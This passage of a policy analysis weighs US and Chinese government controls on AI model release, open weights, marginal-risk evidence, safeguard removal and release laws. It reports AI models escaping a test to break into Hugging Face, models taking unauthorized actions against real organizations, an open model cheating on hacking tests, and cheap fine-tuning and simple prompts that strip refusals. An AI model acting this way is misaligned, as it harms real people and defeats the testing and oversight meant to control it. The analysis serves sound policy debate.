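| 1 July | Anthropic restores access after the controls end | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: selected organizations |
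| 8 July | Axios reports that officials have cleared GPT-5.6 | Everyone, once OpenAI launches it |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had no real choice about cooperating, because it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. But OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so some of its cooperation predates the letter to Anthropic. The letter probably matters more for what came afterwards, since any company that refuses a request now knows what the Commerce Department can do.

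### Why the orders worked

The Commerce Department needed only one letter to get Fable withdrawn, though by Anthropic's account hundreds of millions of people could use it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable, but Anthropic could cut that off too. The department had aimed at foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them apart.

Nobody can switch off published weights in that way. In practice, governments can't contain the spread of these weights, as Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available.

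Officials still have some power over open-weight models, because many people can't run the large ones themselves. Most users of Kimi K3 rent it from a hosting company, and the US government could order the American hosts to stop offering it. The government would have to enforce that order against dozens of companies instead of one, and users with their own servers or a foreign host could keep using the model. Someone running a small model on a laptop would hardly be affected. The protection that open weights give against the state therefore depends a great deal on how cheaply people can run the models.

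A government can let a closed model go on sale and stop it later if something goes wrong. Open weights are hard to control after release, so to stop a dangerous open-weight model, the government has to act before publication, which means requiring some form of prior permission. A worried government therefore has more reason to demand a licence for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### The exemption for open models

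On 4 August officials showed the review framework to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks, but people familiar with the meeting said it defined neither term clearly (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). During the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. In September, a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies that the companies know when they are making one.

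*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the White House framework exempts American open-weight models and seems most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This counts against the claim that safety rules target openness, because the most important federal review of AI models so far applies only to closed ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

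The exemption could even help open-weight developers catch up. If the closed labs held back each new model for 30 days and everyone else kept to their schedules, a three-month lead would shrink to two. The gain would probably be smaller, because a lab can do other launch work during the review and developers who distil a closed model also have to wait for its release.

Some open-weight developers were unhappy anyway. They told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" closed models, much as websites dropped small suppliers when Europe's privacy law took effect. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so those developers could not read the rules to prepare for them.

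The exemption may not last either. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. A voluntary review also suits closed American labs, which want to stay on good terms with the government, better than it suits Moonshot or Alibaba. The exemption may therefore reflect where the government has leverage more than how it regards openness.

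It is less clear how voluntary the review is for the companies it does cover. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls it a system of "soft compliance" in which a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a security risk. This is de facto licensing, though fairly mild so far, since the longest known suspension lasted nineteen days and officials have not publicly refused any model permanently.

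### Who gains from discretion

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay written soon after the June order, argues that the order could strengthen both the White House and the leading labs. The NSA can designate a model through a secret procedure, after which officials and the developer decide who gets it. Because the order sets no end date, they could in principle restrict a model to trusted partners permanently. This would give the government control over a valuable technology and the labs official protection for their lead. The labs could also present themselves as responsible while keeping competitors out.

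The essay cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman, which told companies to approach agencies early and position themselves to be designated as trusted partners. The order has no criteria for choosing these partners, so a company's relations with officials may matter more than its security.

Much as the essay predicted, officials approved a short list of customers for the GPT-5.6 preview. A security company on that list had a better tool than its competitors, though only for twelve days. But the developers don't seem to have wanted this arrangement. OpenAI complained about it and pushed for a general release, and Anthropic lost its two best products. The exemption for open models also left the labs' cheapest competitors unrestricted. So far, there is stronger evidence that the White House gained power than that the labs did.

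The labs could still benefit in the longer run, because they have seen the framework and know the officials who run it. A new company whose closed model was capable enough to be covered would face a threshold it had never seen, and regulators tend to decide faster about firms they know.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, is more worried about partisan abuse. It gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a company his family had invested in, or demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release.

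The think tank presents these only as possibilities. Its suspicion has some basis in the Anthropic case. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a legal fight with the company, publicly celebrated the directive. The administration also has critics on the right. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

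Secrecy makes any abuse hard to detect. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework in August, but that the administration had not published it as of 13 October. If officials rejected a model for political reasons, outsiders would have no published standard to judge the decision against.

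### The case for a power to stop a model

Most of these critics accept that a government sometimes needs to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Dario Amodei had called for such a law days before the letter arrived.

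Events in July made the case more pressing. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Mitchell reports that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its own tests that month, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored a bill for an AI kill switch, argued in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony.

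These incidents are a better argument for emergency shutdowns than for licences. They happened during testing, and at least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them. They do show that a company's own controls can fail badly, and the public would have had no say in how much risk the company took.

A lab without outside oversight also has power over who may use AI. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to partners it chose before the government said anything, and an organization that Anthropic turned down could not appeal to a court. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no lab should make such decisions alone.

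A lab's refusal does less damage than a government's, though, because the customer can try another lab, whereas the government can give the same order to every American lab at once. But voters can replace a government, and judges can overrule it if they act in time. Open weights limit the power of both labs and governments, which also makes it harder for anyone to stop a model that really is dangerous.

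### Restrictions on Chinese models in the United States

The August framework does nothing about Chinese models, but officials have considered several other measures. In 2025 the administration discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee for any model, so the order would have worked much like a ban. The NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director considered an official warning against Chinese models, which would not have been binding but might have discouraged banks and hospitals from using them.

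The Commerce Department also considered restrictions based on a 2019 order about foreign technology in American supply chains. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that order a poor basis for the Fable directive because it targets imports from foreign adversaries. For the same reason, the order would suit a ban on Chinese models much better. But the emergency-powers law behind the order doesn't let the president block "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

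The sanctions that Scott Bessent threatened in July would punish particular companies. Proposals to stop the government from buying Chinese models are narrower and have got further in Congress. They include a House bill, H.R. 10670, and section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed different versions of the defence bill, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compare in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Senators were still disputing other parts of the bill on 12 November, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

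The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still weighing chip controls for the same bill, so section 1651 had not become law by then. The House and Senate can easily drop a provision that came from one chamber when they agree on a final text. H.R. 10670 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

A ban on government purchases leaves private users free to download any model. It could still affect them if it also covered contractors, as Senator Cotton has proposed. A company that sells software to both the Pentagon and private customers might drop Chinese models from all its products to avoid maintaining two versions, as many software firms did with encryption in the 1990s.

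### China's open releases and state control

China's government permits open releases while keeping tight control over AI services at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms with the authorities, and ensure that the chatbots' output respects "core socialist values". These rules don't apply to a company that only publishes weights for foreigners to download. DeepSeek's R1 nonetheless avoided subjects the government suppresses, wherever people ran it, until outsiders retrained it.

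In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or paid interfaces. The Fable directive did almost the opposite, cutting off foreigners' use of a model whose weights never left Anthropic.

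The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to stop using K3. New open-source exports would need a simplified licence, which officials could still refuse or delay. Chinese developers supply most of the open-weight models that American customers use, so if the final list covers frontier language models, China's commerce ministry would have some control over the main alternative to the American labs. But the ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and it would lose a good deal of influence abroad if it cut off the supply.

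Developers have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final rules take effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Registration gives officials notice of a release but doesn't stop it.

### Allies who depend on American models

The Fable directive treated America's allies the same as its adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyberdefences. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still asking officials to approve its international partners.

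The August framework did little to reassure allied governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether allies could count as trusted partners. In October, Conner was still asking whether the framework would stop American companies from sharing models with them at all. An ally that builds its public services or cyberdefences on a closed American model therefore can't know whether it will get the next version, or on what terms.

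Open weights offer partial protection against a cutoff. A foreign ministry could use a closed model for its daily work and keep a downloaded open model in reserve. If Washington cut off access to the closed model, the ministry could run the open one on its own machines without anyone's permission, though with worse results. Choosing a reserve is awkward because the best open models are Chinese. The downloaded copy would keep working whatever Washington or Beijing decided, but the ministry would have to replace it every few months to stay close to the frontier, so it would still need a developer to keep releasing new open models.

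## How strong is the safety case for restricting release?

A criminal gang can keep a downloaded model in reserve as easily as a foreign ministry can. People who want to restrict the release of weights on safety grounds usually rely on five premises:

1. Some AI models can help people cause mass harm, or soon will.
2. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or recall it.
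3. People can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights.
4. Defenders can't adapt before attackers start using the model.
5. A restriction would keep the model from the people who would misuse it.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose the ability to monitor and recall a model once they release its weights. Even the signatories of NVIDIA's July letter accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. Whether the other premises hold depends on the model and the kind of harm, and the evidence about hacking differs a good deal from the evidence about biological weapons.

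### Marginal risk

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford and Princeton, led by Rishi Bommasani, proposed that governments judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and tools such as web search already pose. By this standard, a model that explains how anthrax spreads adds little risk if a library book explains it equally well. According to ComplexDiscovery, the researchers thought the evidence of added danger was thin compared with the alarm in policy debates. They published a shorter version of their proposal in *Science* in 2024.

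In another 2024 paper, Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a proper study of marginal risk should identify a threat and establish how serious it is and how well society copes with it without open models. It should then measure how much risk open models add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the evidence and not to restrict open weights immediately.

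The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what else attackers can get, so it changes as AI develops. In 2023 someone without an open model could often get past a closed model's refusals with the right prompts. That seems to have become harder. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple ways of getting past safeguards worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, but never on the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and knows its own safeguards best. But if their results are roughly right, publishing a model's weights now adds more to what attackers can do than selling access to an equally capable closed model.

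OpenAI relied on marginal risk when it decided to publish its gpt-oss model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with open-weight competitors from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues warned, however, that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single one added much. Suppose a government allows any release that increases attackers' abilities by no more than a tenth. Eight releases that each add the full tenth would more than double those abilities (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). A government therefore has to consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms as well as how much risk it adds.

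### How long do safeguards last?

Most developers before OpenAI had tested how often the released version of an open model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead tested what an attacker could make OpenAI's gpt-oss do by modifying it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing power but could not build a comparable model from scratch. After further training, gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general tests. Removing safeguards can also cost much less, and the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

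Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share. A developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the total. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a hazardous-biology test, but did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

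The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguard had. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid the best alternative safeguard, did not affect the filtered models.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can look the information up could use it without a model. This is only partly reassuring, since a model might explain a paper that a novice could not follow.

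It is also unclear how well filtering would work for a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models and might infer some of the missing facts from related ones. Each attempt to restore the filtered knowledge took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed. Partial filtering seems to achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

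Filtering training data is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can leave out much of the literature on dangerous viruses without making the model worse at most tasks, but hacking and programming require many of the same skills.

### What the strongest open models can do: hacking

In 2025 OpenAI's results on hacking were reassuring. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but it improved only slightly on professional-level ones, and without hints it could not break through any of five simulated networks. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. The same faults make a model worse at programming and office work, so developers had strong commercial reasons to fix them, and the results were out of date within a year.

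In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. In one test, models had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in a component of Google's Chrome browser. In another, they had to complete a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except GLM-5.2's score on full browser attacks, which comes from The Decoder.

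| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks that took full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete break-ins | None reported | 1 in 10 attempts | Up to 7 in 10 attempts |

The closed models were tested with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its one complete break-in suggests it could attack a small, badly defended company without human help, if someone first got it into the network. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulated network had no defenders or alarms.

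GLM-5.3 came a month later. Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners tested the model, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier and considered too dangerous for general release.

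CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the top open model for hacking supports the same conclusion. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, reported that the model carried out some successful multistage attacks. It also found that the model got some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), so high scores on hacking tests may somewhat exaggerate its skill.

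There is much less evidence of real attacks using open-weight models than of the models' ability to assist them. The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. If these reports are right, open weights have already contributed to serious crime, but the reports don't show that the attacker would have failed without the model.

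A model's price may matter to criminals as much as its ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but someone attacking thousands of weak targets could make about seventy times as many attempts with it for the same money.

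None of this amounts to mass harm yet. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but the tests measure break-ins on small networks, and the known crimes are ordinary ones on a larger scale. The evidence on hacking supports the first premise well if the harm in question is expensive and widespread damage, but much less well if it is mass death.

### What the strongest open models can do: biology

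*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models outperformed experts with doctorates on some chemistry and biology tasks.

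The published evidence on open models is older or less direct. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it further on biology. The resulting model scored one point above OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of four tests and below it on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. The lead over R1 may overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers had not given competing open models the same extra training.

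OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. But in July 2025 it decided, as a precaution, to treat its closed ChatGPT Agent as High. AISI's trends report puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general, so open models with biological knowledge similar to ChatGPT Agent's may well have existed since early 2026.

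Government tests have not settled how strong the safety case for restricting release is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how often the model answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models and fewer than other Chinese models.

Answering test questions correctly would not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Researchers assess this risk with written tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help, and trials that compare people working with a model to people working without one. The trials come closest to measuring a model's effect, but all these methods are still immature and researchers often keep the details secret, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Secrecy may keep dangerous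 information from spreading, but it also prevents others from checking the work. Some written tests have simpler faults. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a widely used set of four-option biology questions, where random guessing would score 25 per cent.

Experts have become more worried, though the risk remains uncertain. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by a large panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it was unclear how AI affects the making of pandemic pathogens in the real world, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The 2026 edition noted that several companies had since added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. These results are a reason for caution, but they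 fall far short of showing that such help is likely.

### Attack and defence

The signatories of the industry letter argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. Dario Amodei replied on the Anthropic website that attackers could just as easily gain more than defenders. His main example is biology, while the letter's argument about defenders concerns cybersecurity, so both could be right.

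The best evidence for the letter is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Leading American closed models refused to process the evidence of the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face instead used an open Chinese model to help contain the break-in. The attackers were closed models, so a rule against publishing weights would not have affected the attack and could have taken away one of the tools used against it.

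One incident at a company full of AI specialists can't show that open weights help defenders on balance. Closed labs could also solve the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using the models best suited to finding exploits. But a company that hasn't registered when an attack begins would have to wait, and the labs would decide who qualifies.

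Open models may currently be more useful to defenders than the attack tests suggest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. It was far behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, but the tests aren't directly comparable, and attackers need to find flaws too.

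Unlike open models, closed models can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, and Fasano and colleagues say that these organizations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

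How much time they have depends on the lag between closed and open models. AISI's latest figure for the lag in hacking is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Suppose organizations fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After ten months, 11 per cent would still be exposed, compared with 41 per cent after four. Shortening the lag from ten months to four would therefore nearly quadruple the number of systems that an attacker with an open model could still break into.

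Defence is slower in biology than in software, where a fix can be copied at almost no cost and reach millions of computers in a day. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against those viruses would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but Americans outside trials were not vaccinated until December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of that time, so a model that designed vaccines faster would not have helped much.

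Someone who knows how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that society should rely on such controls as well as on model developers. These controls would help less if Amodei is right that attackers will need only widely available materials.

Existing rules may also hinder defence. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American export regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons. Overall, the fourth premise looks stronger for biology than for hacking, though it depends on a threat that nobody has demonstrated.

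### Would a national rule keep models from attackers?

Suppose that some open models really are too dangerous to publish. An American ban on publishing them would still make little difference to attackers if they could download something as good from China. Let *A* be the ability of the best American open model and *F* that of the best foreign one. Attackers will use whichever is better, so the ban takes away

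max(*A*, *F*) − *F*

which is zero whenever the foreign model is at least as good. The best Chinese open model is currently ahead of the best American one in general ability, so an American ban would deprive attackers of nothing, though it would deprive everyone else of American models. A difference in some specialized skill could change this, if an American open model happened to be better at biology, for example.

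Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do no better, as Amodei conceded in July, because the ban would not bind the attackers. His concession matters more than most critics' arguments, since he takes the danger of misuse very seriously and his company would profit from such a ban.

The ban could also backfire abroad. An essay in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese progress and would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. If Chinese developers use weaker safeguards, as the CAISI and Anthropic tests suggest, the models people use could become easier to misuse on average. Another Just Security essay notes that export controls on open models do little to prevent misuse at home.

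National rules could still help in some cases. If an American developer were about to publish the first open model with a dangerous ability, and foreign developers were three months behind, a restriction would give defenders three more months. It would give them longer if the foreign developers depended on American chips or on distilling American models. Khawam's argument for controlling chokepoints applies here, and Amodei argues that limits on chip sales would reduce misuse by slowing the training of models that American law can't reach.

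Governments can also work through hosting companies, which most users of large open models depend on. Stout, who opposes restrictions on weights, argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. These companies could watch for misuse, but they would miss attackers who run a model on their own computers or stolen ones.

Amodei therefore says that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need to include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would suffer from a pandemic too. Z.ai's two-week delay is a small sign that Chinese developers recognize some of the danger, and China's draft export rules could let its government stop a release. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 anyway, and those rules aren't designed to support joint testing with the United States. The Soviet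 Union ran a secret biological-weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, despite a shared interest in avoiding them.

This makes the fifth premise the weakest for any country acting alone. The problem would be less serious if the few countries whose developers can train frontier models reached an agreement, because far fewer organizations can train such models than can download and misuse them.

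### How much harm would justify the loss of competition?

Ignoring everything that is hard to express in money, a restriction is worth its cost if

*p* × *f* × *H* > *L*

where *p* is the yearly probability that an open-weight model will contribute decisively to a disaster, *f* is the share of such disasters that the restriction would prevent, *H* is the damage from one disaster and *L* is the yearly loss from weaker competition. If one disaster would cost $1 trillion, the restriction breaks even at these yearly probabilities:

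| Yearly loss | Restriction prevents half of disasters | Restriction prevents one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 2% | 20% |

The $1 billion loss falls within Nagle and Yue's estimate of what moving every user of an open model to a closed one would have cost in 2025. The higher figure allows for growth in use since then. A worse disaster would lower all four probabilities. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output. Damage on that scale would reduce the 2 per cent in the table to less than 0.2 per cent.

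To justify a national restriction that prevents one disaster in twenty, the probability of disaster has to be ten times as high as for an international restriction that prevents half. Bringing China into an agreement could therefore strengthen the safety case as much as finding that the danger was ten times greater than thought.

Nobody has a good estimate of *p*. No disaster of this kind has happened, so there is no historical rate, and nobody can convert test scores into a probability without knowing how many people would try to cause a disaster and how many of them would fail for other reasons. The share that a restriction prevents, *f*, is equally uncertain, and it has to exclude any attacks that defenders would have stopped with the help of open models. If open weights helped defenders more than attackers, *f* would be negative.

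The loss of competition is only slightly easier to measure. Nagle and Yue had to extrapolate from one small gateway. Some of the extra money customers paid would go to the closed labs as profit, so it would not be lost to society as a whole. But the estimate leaves out slower innovation, the power governments gain over users, and the loss of safety research that needs access to weights, including some of AISI's own. It also omits the value of a dissident being able to use AI in private.

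Both kinds of loss involve more than money, and the formula doesn't account for how a disaster could itself lead to concentrated power. If a model with published weights contributed to a catastrophe, governments might take emergency control of AI and concentrate power far more than an earlier, limited restriction would have.

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should restrict open models only when evidence of unacceptable risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. Its claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was defensible in August 2025, but is no longer defensible for hacking. Its concern about the quality of the evidence is still reasonable for biology.

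A developer can publish a model's weights after a delay but can't take them back once they are public, which favours caution about any model that might help someone start a pandemic. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because the firms and officials who benefit from them will defend them. A delay that ends automatically would reduce that problem, but it would protect the public only if attackers could not download an equally capable foreign model in the meantime.

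## Can release rules be written so that they do not protect incumbents?

Whether a release rule protects the incumbent labs depends mostly on whom it burdens, how much discretion it gives officials, and whether the developer of an open-weight model can comply. A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. A test with a published pass mark leaves officials little discretion, but a start-up may not be able to afford it. If a rule requires developers to recall copies of a model, exempting small firms doesn't help a large developer such as Amazon, which can't recall open weights that others have downloaded. An automatic end date is one way to limit the protection a rule gives incumbents.

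Two invented companies make the differences easier to see. The start-up earns $20 million a year, publishes all its weights and trained its latest model with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The lab earns $30 billion, sells only closed models and used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers like to count operations because developers know the number before anyone has tested the model. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations takes

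10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about $140 million. The start-up's latest model would have cost about half that.

### Laws that legislatures have already passed

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Based on the figures above, that much computing costs about $14 million. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act encourages simpler procedures for small firms but doesn't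 exempt them.

Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, the open-source relief also excludes models whose licence requires some users to sign a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's resale terms would probably disqualify it whatever its size. To keep the relief, a developer has to give up one of the few ways of earning money from published weights.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

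| Law | Start-up now | Start-up after training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All the duties above | The same | The same |
| SB 53 | None | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 15 days | The same, plus a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | None | Much as in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Much as in California, under a new state office |

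Crossing the threshold adds little burden for the start-up under California's rules. It can write the report before it publishes the weights, and it doesn't need anyone's approval to release them. In Europe the threshold is lower and crossing it adds a larger burden. The start-up can do the testing if it can pay for it, but its duties to reduce risks and report incidents continue after release, when it can't see what users are doing. The EU's voluntary code of practice solves one such problem by requiring developers to guard weights only until they publish them. It is much less clear how far a developer is responsible for copies that other people have modified.

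AI Frontiers called such thresholds a "regulatory cliff" in 2025, because an open-weight developer that crosses one may face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. That description fits the European threshold fairly well, but not SB 53, which California passed a month later.

Release rules can also cover companies that only fine-tune other people's weights. SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training together with that used in any later fine-tuning. Read literally, the law could make a start-up a "frontier developer" for spending $50,000 to adapt a model already above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company as the developer of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

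### The proposals of 2026

Four American proposals would go further or try something different. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create federal reporting and audit duties and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require large AI services to keep the ability to shut down. Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block releases. In October the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a legal safe harbour for labs that publish weights.

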